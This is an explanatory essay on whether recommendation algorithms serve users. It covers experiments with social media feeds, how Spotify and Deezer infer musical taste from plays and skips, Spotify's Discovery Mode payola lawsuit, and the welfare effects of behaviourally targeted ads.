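Twenty people aged 19 to 24 then took part in an interview. Each chose one of three imaginary users: a liberal activist, an undecided "free thinker" or a young conservative. They explained what values that user's feed should follow, then ranked or threw out posts from a set of 15. Afterwards the researchers showed them the same posts ranked by engagement on Facebook.

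The participants' feeds resembled the engagement ranking even less than random selections from the same posts did. Participants' feeds put trustworthy sources near the top, and participants mostly found them more satisfying. But the participants were comparing their own work with somebody else's, and the engagement ranking was cruder than a real feed because it wasn't personalised.

Participants spoke most about balance and accuracy, and only five mentioned entertainment. These values sometimes conflicted. One participant hesitated over a post that was accurate but likely to set the parties against each other. Another put Fox News and CNN side by side so that the imaginary user wouldn't get only one kind of content.

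Four of the 20 people ended up with a feed close to the engagement ranking. Two did it on purpose, and one explained that a company's goal is to keep people on the site. The other two wanted a trustworthy feed but didn't know which outlets to trust, so they chose posts that grabbed attention. Asking people for their values won't produce the feed they describe if they can't tell which posts fit those values.

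Kim and colleagues interviewed only people whose reactions and coins had disagreed, excluding four who did not show this gap. We can learn from their interviews how people think about the gap, but not how common it is.

The feeds in Kim and colleagues' study contained about as much political variety as the engagement ranking, whereas Milli and colleagues found that ranking posts by people's ratings removed those from the other political side. The studies differ in many ways, and Kim and colleagues chose their 15 posts to include views from both sides. But another plausible reason for the different results is that people recommend balance to others more readily than they choose it for themselves. A company that wanted to follow stated preferences would have to decide which question to ask, because "what should this person see?" and "do you want to see this?" may lead to different feeds.

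### Friends, strangers and advertisements

Many people joined social media to keep up with people they knew. In February 2026, the polling company Survation asked 1,000 people in the UK to categorise the top four posts in the feed they used most. The think tank IPPR commissioned the survey, and its press release *Revealed* (2026) reports that 18% of the posts came from someone the user knew. Influencers, public figures and recommended content made up 35%, and adverts and brands 29%. On TikTok and X, only one post in ten came from friends or family.

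Quinn reports in *Influencers and Ads Make Up 64% of Some Users’ Social Feeds* that Mark Zuckerberg told an American court in 2025 that Facebook's main purpose "wasn't really to connect with friends anymore". In 2018 he had reorganised the feed around "meaningful social interactions".

IPPR presents the 18% as a sign that platforms have put profit before people. It might be, but the figure measures what was in people's feeds, not what they wanted there. Someone who opens Facebook for news of her cousin can fairly complain if she gets videos of a skilled cook instead, but someone who opens TikTok to watch that cook may not want posts from her cousin. To distinguish these cases, Survation would have had to ask people how many posts from friends they hoped to see. The mismatch is clearer for adverts, which fund the service but which few people open an app to see.

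Some users appear actively dissatisfied with their feeds. In Cybersmile's *Forced Feed 2026* (2026), a British campaign report, half of the respondents said they had tried to change their algorithm after seeing something harmful or unwanted. The question doesn't distinguish harmful posts from dull ones, or people who do this once a year from those who do it every night.

### What happens when researchers change the feed

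Surveys and audits record what people think of a feed at one moment, while experiments can show what happens when people use a different feed for weeks.

In the best-known experiment, run during the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to replace some Facebook and Instagram users' ranked feeds with chronological ones. According to *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), these users engaged less and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but their political attitudes and hostility towards the other party did not detectably change.

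*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* points out that Guess and colleagues didn't account for temporary emergency changes Facebook made to its algorithm after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. The ranked feed used for comparison therefore contained less misinformation than usual for part of the experiment, which matters most for conclusions about misinformation.

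Gauthier and colleagues ran an experiment on X in the summer of 2023, without the company's help. They paid 4,965 American users to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% had been using the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24% the chronological one. The researchers could therefore study the effects of turning ranking on as well as off.

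As on Facebook, switching off the ranked feed had no detectable effect on attitudes. But people who moved from the chronological to the ranked feed became more conservative in their policy priorities and in their views on the investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. The effect on a combined index was 0.12 standard deviations. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the other party.

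The researchers' explanation is that ranking changes whom people follow. X's ranked feed showed more posts from conservative activists, and some of the people newly exposed to it began to follow such accounts. By the end, 11.7% of this group followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who had stayed on the chronological feed. Someone who later turns ranking off still sees the accounts she found through it. (The people who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways that the researchers couldn't measure.)

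The algorithm suggested some of the accounts that users follow, which complicates every comparison between chronological and ranked feeds, including the Twitter audit. If those suggestions were good, they improved the chronological feed too, and part of that improvement is due to ranking. If they led users to angrier accounts, the chronological feed is angrier than it would otherwise have been, and the audit understates the effect of ranking.

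The experiment on X also found that posts by news organisations made up 27% of the chronological feed but 11% of the ranked one, while the share from entertainment accounts rose from 42% to 52%. About 70% of participants said they used X for hard news, so ranking seems to have reduced the content that most of them said they came for. They may not have missed the extra posts, however, since news outlets post so often.

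*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings designed mainly to ease political hostility, rather than a chronological feed. Between September 2024 and February 2025, 9,386 Americans used a browser extension that either kept the normal ranking or applied one of the alternatives on the desktop versions of Facebook, X and Reddit. The table gives the average result for all five alternatives, next to the results of the other experiments.

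| Platform and year | Change to the feed | Use | Political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Ranked to chronological | Fell | No detectable change |
| X, 2023 | Chronological to ranked | Rose | More conservative on policy and current news |
| X, 2023 | Ranked to chronological | Slight fall, possibly chance | No detectable change |
| Facebook, X and Reddit, 2024–25 | Normal ranking to alternatives | Fell slightly on Facebook and Reddit, rose slightly on X | Slightly less hostility between parties |

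### Attitudes are not satisfaction

The Facebook and Instagram result, which people often cite to argue that feed algorithms do little harm, is good evidence about political attitudes over three months, but it can't show whether users got what they wanted. A woman whose feed fills with baking videos will keep her views on immigration whether she loves the videos or is sick of them. The shift in opinion on X may worry anyone who cares about elections, but it doesn't prove that the feed failed the people whose opinions shifted. A man who discovers a commentator he admires may change his mind about Ukraine and be grateful for the recommendation.

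Measures of wellbeing don't show whether a feed gives people what they want either. Gauthier and colleagues asked participants about their satisfaction with life and found no significant effect in either direction. A few weeks of better or worse posts would have to matter a great deal to change how someone rates her whole life.

The results on use are better evidence of the gap between behaviour and choice, particularly for the people on X who had been using the chronological feed. Ranking was the default, so most of them must have turned it off. When the researchers moved some of them to the ranked feed, 82% used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. A company would read the extra use as approval, although it came from people most of whom had opted out of ranking. They may have discovered that they liked the ranked feed, or they may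 have turned it off originally because they knew it would keep them on X longer. We can't tell which from the experiment, because nobody asked them at the end which feed they would rather keep.

Stray and colleagues also asked people about their experiences on the platforms. With the alternative rankings, people reported slightly worse experiences, even though time on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day and hostility between the parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations. Wellbeing didn't change. All of these effects are small, and the result for experiences covers the three platforms together, so it doesn't show that the people who spent longer on X enjoyed it less.

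## Does a streaming service play what the listener wants to hear?

Music should be an easier case than a social feed. Most people who open Spotify, or its smaller French rival Deezer, want to hear something they like, and many of them pay for it every month. Neither company gains anything by making them angry. Both publish research on their recommenders, so outsiders can see in some detail what the companies measure and try to increase.

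### What the services measure

A music service records which tracks a person plays, how much of each she hears, what she skips, saves and searches for, and which days she returns. Few people rate songs. *Why People Skip Music?* (2023) points out that while an automatic playlist or radio station is running, the service has to rely almost entirely on signals such as skips.

Researchers often treat a play of less than 30 seconds as a skip. *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability* (2025) does this with data from the listening site Last.fm and counts longer plays as positive feedback. Villermet, Poiroux and colleagues (2021) used the same cutoff in *Follow the guides*, which draws on a year of records from 8,639 paying Deezer subscribers in France.

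Tomasi, Cauteruccio and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Music Playlist Generation via Simulation-based Reinforcement Learning*, describe how Spotify can build a playlist from such signals. The engineers first shuffled the songs in some real listening sessions and recorded what people did. From this they trained a model to predict whether a given person will finish a track, skip it or play it beyond a set number of seconds. The model then served as a simulated listener. A second program offered it one song after another and learned which choices kept it playing. (Trying out every playlist isn't possible, since there are about 10⁸⁹ ways to draw 30 tracks in order from 1,000 candidates.)

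Tomasi and colleagues say that services judge the results by measures such as average streaming time or the number of days a person is active. They call these "user satisfaction metrics", although nobody asks users whether they are satisfied. *Carousel Personalization in Music Streaming Apps with Contextual Bandits* (2020) reports that Deezer has judged its rows of suggested playlists in a similar way, by how often people who saw a playlist played it.

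### A play is not always a preference

Subscribers in Villermet and colleagues' study averaged about 16 plays a day. If one of them played two-minute recordings of rain for a baby who slept for eight hours, that night would add 240 plays with no skips, as many plays as 15 days of ordinary listening. A service that treats plays as a sign of liking would then count rain recordings among the family's favorites.

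Skips are more informative, but people also skip songs they like. *Negative Feedback for Music Personalization* (2024) compared skips with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on the American service Pandora. In its model's internal representation, a skip had a similarity of 0.82 to a thumbs-down and 0.16 to a thumbs-up. So a skip usually resembles a dislike, but the model represented them differently, perhaps because some people give a song a thumbs-up and then skip it.

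A shared account causes more trouble, as with the father whose app plays him nursery rhymes because his daughter borrowed his phone. Many recommenders give each song a position in an abstract space, where songs that people tend to put in the same playlist are close together. *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) reports that Spotify's version had 40 dimensions and was built from more than 850 million playlists. The paper defines a person's taste profile as the average position of the songs she has played over some period.

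Two dimensions are enough to show what can go wrong. Put jazz at (1, 0) and nursery rhymes at (0, 1), and suppose the account has 60 jazz plays and 140 nursery rhymes in a month. The profile is then (0.3, 0.7). The software compares directions, so that 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation:

| Candidate | Position | Match with the account |
|---|---|---|
| Jazz track | (1, 0) | 0.39 |
| Nursery rhyme | (0, 1) | 0.92 |
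| Swing version of a nursery rhyme | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.93 |

When a father and daughter share an account, the best match is a song that neither asked for. Real systems also use the time of day and the device, which might distinguish the father's evening listening from his daughter's afternoon listening, but not if both listen in the same car. Tomasi and colleagues give a mix of adult and children's music as an example of a bad playlist.

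A past phase can linger in a profile for the same reason. Suppose a woman plays 3,000 sad ballads after a divorce, then moves on and plays 500 dance tracks by summer. If the profile covers her whole history, it is still 86% ballads. A profile that covered only the last month would leave out the ballads, but it would also leave out the jazz that the father neglected during December.

Even perfect knowledge of a listener's taste doesn't show what she wants to hear at the moment. Deezer's Flow is a button that starts an endless personal playlist, mixing favourites with new songs. In *Flow Moods*, Bontempelli, Chapus and colleagues (2022) report that some users complained about songs arriving "at the wrong time". They liked calm music while working but not at a Friday night party. Likes, skips and exclusions were a clumsy way to express this, because a skip meant "not now" and Flow had no such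 category.

Deezer had not learned from years of listening data what mood a user wanted, so it let users choose. Its music editors labelled thousands of songs as fitting or not fitting six moods, such as "Focus" and "Party". Engineers trained a classifier for each mood on the sound of those songs, then used it to score millions of others. Since October 2021, users have been able to pick a mood on a wheel with a single tap, and Flow then plays only songs near their taste that score high enough for that mood. In two weeks of April 2022, people used "Party" more on Fridays and weekends and "Focus" more on weekdays.

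Other controls deal with the shared account. Spotify lets listeners exclude a playlist from their taste profile, which reduces the playlist's influence on later recommendations, and Apple Music has a switch that stops a device from adding to the listening history. If the father excludes the nursery rhymes, his profile returns to (1, 0) and the jazz track becomes a perfect match. This works well because he and the company want the same thing, but he still has to know the control exists and remember to use it before the next long drive.

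### Do recommendations narrow what people hear?

Anderson and colleagues examined about 70 billion plays by more than 100 million paying Spotify users in July 2019. They scored how similar the songs each person played were to that person's average, so a low score means varied listening. They compared songs people had looked up or collected themselves with songs from personalised playlists, curated playlists and radio.

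Most listeners chose more varied music for themselves than they heard through recommendations. People whose listening had become more varied since July 2018 had also tended to move away from recommendations and towards their own playlists. Among the most active users of the free version in July 2018, those with the most varied listening were 35 percentage points more likely to be paying subscribers a year later than those with the least varied.

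Anderson and colleagues describe these links only as associations. People may turn to recommendations when they want more of the same, and a keen music lover may both explore widely and keep paying. Sharing an account also affects the measure. The father in the example scores 1, the narrowest possible, when he listens alone, but the account scores 0.76 when his daughter uses it too, so the household looks more adventurous than he is. If shared accounts are also harder to cancel, families could explain part of the link between varied listening and loyalty.

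*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, 2020) gives firmer evidence about cause because it reports an experiment. Some Spotify users got podcast recommendations based on the music they played, while others got podcasts that were popular with people of their age and sex. Personalisation raised podcast streams by 28.9% but reduced the variety of podcasts each person streamed by about 11.5%. Variety across all users rose because people no longer got the same popular shows.

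Deezer's records seem at first to show the opposite. Villermet and colleagues counted songs suggested by algorithms separately from songs that human editors had put in playlists, whereas Anderson and colleagues had counted them together. Subscribers who relied heavily on the algorithm repeated songs less than those who chose nearly everything themselves. Algorithms also supplied 14% of all plays but only 9% of plays of the 73 most popular artists, while editors supplied a larger share of those artists' plays than of all plays.

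Both findings can be true because the studies measure different things. A listener who lets the algorithm run might hear 40 new songs by 40 obscure bands that all sound alike. Her listening would be exploratory by Villermet's measure but narrow by Anderson's. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), a simulation on Last.fm data, found that people's listening became more varied as they accepted more recommendations. This finding is also compatible with Anderson's, because its measure of variety depends on how evenly plays are spread over items, not on whether the items resemble each other.

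Whether a recommender seems to narrow listening also depends on what it is compared with. *Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption* (2020) found that people who took up Spotify went on to hear a wider range of music and, after adjusting for that wider range, that their listening overlapped less with other people's. A recommender may therefore offer a narrower range than a person's own searches on Spotify, even if joining the service widened her listening overall. People also choose most of what they hear themselves, including 79% of plays in the Deezer data.

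It is also unclear how much variety people want. A listener who wants to hear only Bach gets a low diversity score even if the service suits him perfectly. *Familiarizing with Music* (2025) combined Deezer's listening records with a survey on how interested people were in unfamiliar music, and found that patterns of discovery differed with their answers. A recommender that pushed everyone towards the same amount of novelty would suit many of them badly.

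Interviews suggest that most people don't think very hard about this. Porcaro and Monaldi (2025) interviewed 21 Italian listeners in the autumn of 2023 for *Recommender systems, representativeness, and online music*. The listeners' use of the platforms was mostly routine, and they understood little about how recommendations work and felt detached from the process. One found suggestions of similar bands very useful and accepted that some would not suit them, calling this "a normal process". The tone is calmer than that of Bucher's interviewees, though Porcaro and Monaldi did not select people for having complained. An Australian listener in InDaily's *‘I almost feel like stuck in a rut’* (2024) was less content and wanted to find something new.

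After a parliamentary inquiry into streaming, the UK government's data ethics centre commissioned a review of the research. The review, *The impact of algorithmically driven recommendation systems on music consumption and production* (Hesmondhalgh, Campos Valverde and colleagues, 2023), found very little public research on how these recommenders work in practice or how they affect listeners. Much of what exists relies on simulations or on company data that nobody else can check. The two largest studies above, of Spotify and Deezer, both have authors from the company studied.

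### How much of a hit is taste?

One concern the British review examined was popularity bias, the tendency to recommend what is already popular. The MusicLab experiment shows that popularity is a poor guide to what people would choose for themselves. Its 14,341 participants could download any of 48 songs. Some saw only the titles, while others joined one of eight separate "worlds" and also saw how many people in their world had downloaded each song.

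The song "Lockdown" by 52metro ranked 26th among people who saw no download counts. Among separate groups who did see them, it ranked first in one and 40th in another. The best-rated songs rarely did badly and the worst-rated rarely did well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere. When the researchers replaced an unordered grid of songs with a list ranked by downloads, the most popular songs led by more and became harder to predict.

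In a 2008 follow-up, Salganik and Watts secretly reversed the ranking, so that the least popular songs appeared to be hits. Many songs kept their false success or failure, though the best ones climbed back over time. People also downloaded fewer songs overall, so they ended up with less music they wanted because of the misleading chart.

Airoldi's attempt to map musical taste, mentioned earlier, led to a 2016 article with Davide Beraldo and Alessandro Gandini on YouTube's recommendations. They started from some music videos, followed the "related videos" from each to the next, and obtained a network of 22,141 videos. Most of the clusters corresponded to familiar genres, but some grouped music by the situation in which people used it, such as relaxing. Nobody at YouTube had to define relaxing music as a category for such a cluster to form. In a 2021 article on Italian music, Airoldi argued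 that the platform's recommendations help reproduce existing boundaries between tastes, as one would expect from machine socialisation.

Such links help someone who wants to relax, but not someone who wants to know what else the pianist recorded. Even so, personal ranking does better than a chart. Anderson and colleagues tested three ways of ordering songs in Spotify's playlists of hits from each decade for a week, on 540,000 users of the free version. Ranking songs by closeness to the listener's profile rather than by popularity raised plays by 26% among people with narrow tastes and by 10% among people with broad ones. Skips also rose, but by less than 5% in both groups.

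### Recommendations that people return to

The strongest evidence that Spotify's recommendations help listeners comes from podcasts. In *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023) write that companies almost always train recommenders on short-term measures. At Spotify, separate teams ran the home page, search and playlists, and each tried to improve short-term measures, such as whether someone played something after a search. But the podcasts people are most likely to try are often not the ones they keep listening to.

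They therefore changed the score to:

score = chance that she tries the show × (1 + expected number of days she returns to it in the next 60)

Suppose a celebrity gossip show has a 10% chance of a first play, and people who play it return on two later days. It scores 0.10 × 3 = 0.30. A history show with a 6% chance and nine return days scores 0.06 × 10 = 0.60. The old system would have recommended the gossip show, but the new one recommends the history show.

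In the first test, each user received one recommendation. Fewer people tried the show the new formula picked, but over 60 days they spent 81% more minutes on it. The median listener's minutes rose by a similar amount, so the increase didn't come from just a few enthusiasts. These figures exclude the 37% of users for whom every formula tested picked the same show. In a nine-week test of a whole row of recommendations, the new formula raised total podcast listening by 1.7% in the eighth week, and 5.4% more people found at least one show they kept listening to.

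Coming back to a show on several days over two months is much better evidence that a listener likes it than one click, because people have time to forget a show they didn't enjoy. Returning is still only indirect evidence, since people also do it out of habit, but a weekly history programme is less habit-forming than an endless feed.

In the first test, the formula could choose from only 3 to 74 shows per country, which editors had picked from podcasts that were original and exclusive to Spotify. So it selected, from shows the company wanted to promote, the one each listener was most likely to keep. The 1.7% gain was in podcast minutes, some of which may have replaced music.

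Spotify's home page had left little room for podcasts and audiobooks because listening histories were mostly music. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (Feijer, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that adjusts the mix of all three to the time and the device, and reports more engagement, particularly with podcasts. A newer system that uses a language model raised the discovery of new shows by up to 14.3%, according to *Deploying Semantic ID-based Generative Retrieval for Large-Scale Podcast Discovery at Spotify* (2026). Someone who opens the app only for music may not regard more podcasts as an improvement.

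### When the service has a reason of its own

The nursery rhymes hurt Spotify without earning it anything, but Spotify does make money from Discovery Mode, which it announced in 2020 as a way for rights-holders to promote a song in return for lower pay. A label or artist marks a track as a priority, and the software raises its chance of being played in certain automatic settings, such as radio and the songs that follow when an album ends. Spotify charges no fee in advance but keeps 30% of the recording royalties from the track's plays in those settings.

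Spotify doesn't publish the size of the boost. Suppose it is 10%, and that a listener has a 60% chance of finishing song A and a 56% chance of finishing song B. Without a boost, A ranks first. If B's label has signed up, B scores 0.56 × 1.1 = 0.616 and ranks above A. The listener hears a song she is slightly less likely to enjoy, and Spotify keeps more of the money. If B would have ranked first anyway, the listener loses nothing, and the label gives up income for no benefit.

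The offer of a boost in return for lower earnings would probably have tempted Michael, the musician in Bucher's study who got 35 plays. It becomes less attractive once every artist accepts it, because equal boosts leave the ranking unchanged while each artist earns less.

On 4 November 2025 a New York subscriber, Genevieve Capolongo, sued Spotify over Discovery Mode, which she called "modern payola", after the old practice of paying radio stations to play records. She said that she had long preferred music outside the mainstream, but that Spotify recommended Drake, Zach Bryan and Justin Bieber. According to Complete Music Update's *Spotify’s Discovery Mode tricks people into listening to Drake, alleges payola lawsuit* (2025), she claimed that Spotify had sold her recommendations "to the highest bidder".

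Spotify called the suit "nonsense" (Music Business Worldwide, *Spotify calls ‘payola’ lawsuit ‘nonsense’ as class action targets playlist practices*) and defended Discovery Mode as transparent and popular with independent musicians (AllHipHop, *Spotify Denies Payola Allegations In New Class Action*).

No court has decided who is right. On 30 April 2026 Judge John Koeltl sent Capolongo's claim to private arbitration and permanently dismissed the class claims, because she had accepted terms of use that require this. The court case is on hold until the arbitration ends, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify wins motion for arbitration in 'payola' lawsuit*. In June the law firm Labaton Keller Sucharow was still inviting Spotify users to sign up, with the prospect of "$500 or more", in *Did Spotify Mislead You About Personalized Music Recommendations?* (2026). It later stopped taking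 clients. A July fact check, Levine's *Spotify Payola Class Action* (2026), confirmed that there was no settlement and no such payout.

Capolongo's list of stars is weak evidence for her case. In the Deezer data, 73 artists account for a quarter of all plays, so an ordinary popularity bias would lead a service to recommend Drake. Listeners can't tell from hearing a song whether it was a paid boost or a poor guess at their taste, which is a good argument for marking boosted songs in the app as they play.

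The journalist Liz Pelly has described a second way to save on royalties. In her book *Mood Machine* (2025) and an article for *Harper's Magazine*, she reported that through a Spotify programme called "Perfect Fit Content", production companies supplied background music on cheaper terms for Spotify, often under the names of artists nobody could trace. By 2023, Pelly wrote, such tracks made up nearly all the music on more than 150 playlists, including "Deep Focus" and "Cocktail Jazz". Spotify denied that it had encouraged its editors to add the music. When similar reports appeared in 2017, the company said it had never created fake artists and that it paid royalties on every track.

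A student who plays the "Deep Focus" playlist for unobtrusive piano music gets what she wanted, but she still loses if editors left out a better pianist because he cost more. Her behaviour wouldn't show the loss, because she isn't paying attention and so doesn't skip tracks. Substituting cheaper music is easiest where listeners' behaviour reveals least about their preferences. A person can use a piece to concentrate and still care who wrote it, though critics often treat such functional listening as inferior to listening for its own sake. *Living with music in the digital age* (Hesmondhalgh and Campos Valverde, 2025) examines this contrast and describes the two kinds of listening as entangled.

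AI-generated tracks raise that question on a larger scale. Deezer (2025) reported receiving about 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, a third of all new music. It has reported higher numbers since. In its survey with the polling firm Ipsos, 97% of 9,000 people in eight countries couldn't tell AI music from human recordings. More than half felt uneasy about this, according to Digital Watch's *Deezer study shows most listeners cannot tell AI music from human tracks*.

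By the standard of revealed preference, a listener who enjoys a track to the end has got what she wanted. Her unease about AI-generated music is a stated preference. The recording doesn't reveal how it was made, so play counts can't measure that unease, and a service can respond to it only by labeling or filtering such tracks. Deezer labels them and keeps them out of its recommendations. Spotify said in September 2025 that it would support credits showing how musicians had used AI and would filter out spam, but would otherwise treat all music equally, regardless of the tools used to make it.

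So far, the problem with AI music is mostly fraud. AI tracks attract only 1–3% of Deezer's streams, and in 2025 up to 85% of those were fraudulent, typically bots playing songs to collect royalties. These royalties come out of the pool for other musicians, so the service gains little. A service would have a conflict of interest if it licensed AI music cheaply and then recommended it, as Pelly says Spotify did with human background music. Bots can also distort the play counts that recommenders learn from. The rapper RBX sued Spotify for failing to stop them. Law360's *Spotify Beats Rapper's Bot-Streaming Royalty Suit For Good* reports that a federal judge in California permanently dismissed the case, finding that Spotify had no duty to protect artists from other people's misconduct.

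### What a subscription changes

Paying gives Spotify's listeners more control over what they hear. Free listeners hear advertisements, can't always pick a song and get only a limited number of skips per hour. Anderson and colleagues found that the music paying users chose for themselves was much more varied than what free users chose, and attributed this to the limits on the free version. The limits may also make the listening data misleading, because a free listener who has run out of skips has to let a song play, which can look as if she liked it.

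But most of the problems in this section also affect people who pay. Capolongo was a subscriber, and the nursery rhymes, the rain and the ballads would distort recommendations on a paid account as easily as on a free one. The service misjudges taste in these cases because it has to infer what people like from what they play.

Subscription services also have conflicts of interest, but of a different kind. A feed that sells advertising earns more when people stay longer, whereas a subscriber pays the same fee however long she listens, so the service gains by keeping her from cancelling and by spending less on the music she hears. Suppose a month of listening generates $100 in recording royalties, and $10 of that comes from plays under Discovery Mode. Spotify keeps $3 of the $10, and the listeners' fees stay the same. Advertising therefore can't be the whole cause of misalignment, though it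 may well explain why some services try to take up so much of people's time.

A subscription also limits how far the company can depart from what listeners want, because a listener who gets too many bad songs can switch to a rival with much the same catalogue. This limit works well when listeners notice the unwanted music, as Capolongo noticed Drake at once, but it hardly works when the service plays a cheaper pianist whom nobody is listening to closely.

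The comparison is limited because nobody has randomly assigned people to paid and advertising-funded versions of the same recommender. Spotify runs both versions in one app, and it could easily be using measures that suit its advertisers even for subscribers who never hear an advertisement.

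## Whose interests does a behaviourally targeted ad serve?

Spotify's subscribers pay for what they hear, while a free social feed gets its money from advertisers, who want something from its users. Behavioural targeting, which means choosing ads based on records of what a person has done, should bring the interests of advertisers and users closer together, because an ad for something a user wants is less annoying and more likely to sell. But she sees that ad only if its seller outbids everyone else who wants her attention.

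### How an ad reaches a person

Suppose a man has fallen behind on his credit card payments. He reads two articles about debt, fills in half of a loan application and then opens Facebook. The ad he sees there comes about in five steps:

1. The lender's website contains a small piece of Meta's code, which reports his visit. Meta matches the report to his account and adds it to what he has done on Facebook and Instagram.
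2. Software draws inferences from these records. Nobody has to write "in debt" next to his name, because a model can learn that people who visit such pages tend to respond to loan ads.
3. Each advertiser describes the people it hopes to reach, picks a goal, such as clicks, applications or purchases, and sets a bid.
4. A model predicts how likely he is to do what each advertiser wants.
5. An auction picks the winning ad.

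The highest bid doesn't always win. Graphed's *What is Facebook Ad Bidding?*, a guide for advertisers, gives the rule as:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The estimated action rate is the prediction from step 4. The quality term reflects things like how often people hide the ad, according to Marin Software's *How to structure for scale on Facebook*.

Suppose two advertisers want to reach the man. An expensive lender bids $20 for an application, and a charity that gives free debt advice bids $5 for an enquiry.

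| Ad | Bid | Chance that he responds | Bid × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive loan | $20 | 1% | $0.20 |
| Free debt advice | $5 | 3% | $0.15 |

Before quality scores are counted, the lender's ad wins, even though the man is three times as likely to respond to the charity's ad as to the lender's. The charity would win only if its quality score were worth over five cents more than the lender's.

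Like the formula for ranking a feed, this one multiplies a prediction by a weight. The company sets the weights in a feed, but here advertisers set them through their bids. A lender that charges high interest can afford to bid more to reach the man than a charity can. His own inclinations still matter, since the loan ad would lose if he had only a 0.5% chance of applying, but the formula weights them by what the advertiser hopes to earn from them.

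### Wrong guesses and unwelcome ones

Bucher's interviewees described wrong guesses about them, such as Kayla's pregnancy apps, and correct guesses about things they didn't want to be reminded of. Similarly, the man in debt may not want a loan ad to appear while he is showing a colleague his holiday photos.

Gillian Brockell, a journalist at *The Washington Post* whose son was stillborn in 2018, wrote an open letter to technology companies. She said they had worked out from her searches, posts and shopping that she was pregnant, but had kept showing her ads for baby products after his death. When she marked the ads as not relevant to her, she began to see ads for nursing bras, apparently because the software had classified her as having given birth. A Facebook executive replied that people could use a setting to block ads about parenting.

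Better data would have spared her the ads for nursing bras. But a system with data about the death might have sold the space to a company that makes memorial jewellery, and she might not have wanted that ad either. An accurate picture of a person's life doesn't show which parts of it she is willing to let advertisers use.

Meta's controls partly reflect this difference. In a report on its compliance with European law, Meta (2026) describes a setting that lets people see fewer ads on a topic, and another that stops Meta from using their activity on other companies' sites and apps to choose ads. The first might have helped Brockell. The second would suit the man in debt better, but he would have to know that the lender's website had sent Meta data about him.

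### Are the advertised products any good?

Most research on targeted ads measures clicks and sales, which show whether an ad worked for the seller. *Behavioral Advertising and Consumer Welfare* (Schnadower Mustri, Adjerid and Acquisti, 2023) instead examines how well off buyers would be if they bought the advertised products.

They ran two experiments. In the first, 489 people browsed a set of websites, and the researchers recorded the addresses of the ads they clicked on. Automated scripts and Google searches were then used to look for competing products, as Digital Content Next's *Is behavioral advertising good for consumers* (2023) explains. (Digital Content Next represents publishers, who compete with Google and Meta for advertising money.) The second experiment covered 493 people and 2,370 products, and Jiang, in *Discussion: Behavioral Advertising and Consumer Welfare*, lists its main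 results:

- Products in targeted ads cost 25% more on average than products from search results.
- Sellers with an F rating were significantly more common among the ads.
- Buying from a targeted ad would leave people better off than buying a product picked at random, but worse off than buying one found by searching.

Participants found the products in targeted ads more relevant and were more inclined to buy them, mainly because they had already searched for those products. An ad for a lamp that someone looked at yesterday saves her little effort. If the lamp costs $50 and a search would turn up a similar one for $40, the ad may cost her $10.

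The auction may partly explain the higher prices, though the experiments didn't test this. A shop that makes $25 on each lamp can bid $20 for a buyer and still profit, while a shop that makes $6 can't. If both ads are equally tempting, the auction will favour the shop with the bigger markup.

Search is a demanding standard, however, because it takes time and people don't search for products they have never heard of. Some of the expensive products may also have been better in ways that prices don't reflect, although the sellers' ratings make this less likely to be the general explanation.

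### A Facebook without ads

Since 2013, Facebook has kept ads out of the main feed for a randomly chosen 0.5% of its users. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) uses this group to test whether ads make Facebook less valuable to the people who see them.

In a spring 2022 survey, 53,083 Facebook users in 13 countries each received a random offer of between $5 and $100 to stop using Facebook for a month. Those who accepted had some chance of receiving the money. The median user who saw no ads would have wanted $31.95 to stop for the month, and the median user who saw ads would have wanted $31.04. The difference of about 90 cents could easily be due to chance.

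This experiment is the best evidence that ads do the typical user little harm, and it counts against the view that people are miserable putting up with them. But it could reliably detect only a difference of at least $3.18 a month, which happened to be Facebook's average monthly revenue per user worldwide. Ads could therefore have cost the median user almost as much as they earned Facebook per user, and the experiment might have missed it.

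It also compared targeted ads with no ads, so it can't show whether targeting makes ads better or worse. A median doesn't measure the harm to the few people who suffer most, such as those who lose their savings to a fraudulent advertiser. Four of the seven researchers worked for Meta and a fifth had worked there during the research, though outsiders probably couldn't have run such an experiment alone.

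Facebook users who were shown ads spent 9.4% less time on the site than users who weren't. Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't tell whether the ads had sent people to other sites or had taken the place of posts that would have kept them scrolling. Either way, Meta gives up some engagement to show ads.

### What targeting pays for

Moradi, Cheyre and Acquisti note in *Economic Rationales for Regulating Behavioral Ads* that advocates of regulation rely mostly on ethical and legal arguments, while the advertising industry relies on economic ones. The industry's case is stronger than its critics sometimes allow. Facebook's users would have wanted about $31 to give it up for a month, roughly ten times what the company earned from each of them. Many of them couldn't or wouldn't pay for Facebook, and ads let them use it anyway.

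Targeting also helps small firms with unusual products. A woman who makes climbing shoes for very wide feet would waste nearly all the money she spent on a television ad. Suppose she earns $35 on each pair before advertising and spends $30 on targeted ads to sell it. If the cost of finding a buyer rises by a third, to $40, she loses money on every pair and closes the business. Her customers, including those who have never seen one of her ads, can then no longer buy her shoes.

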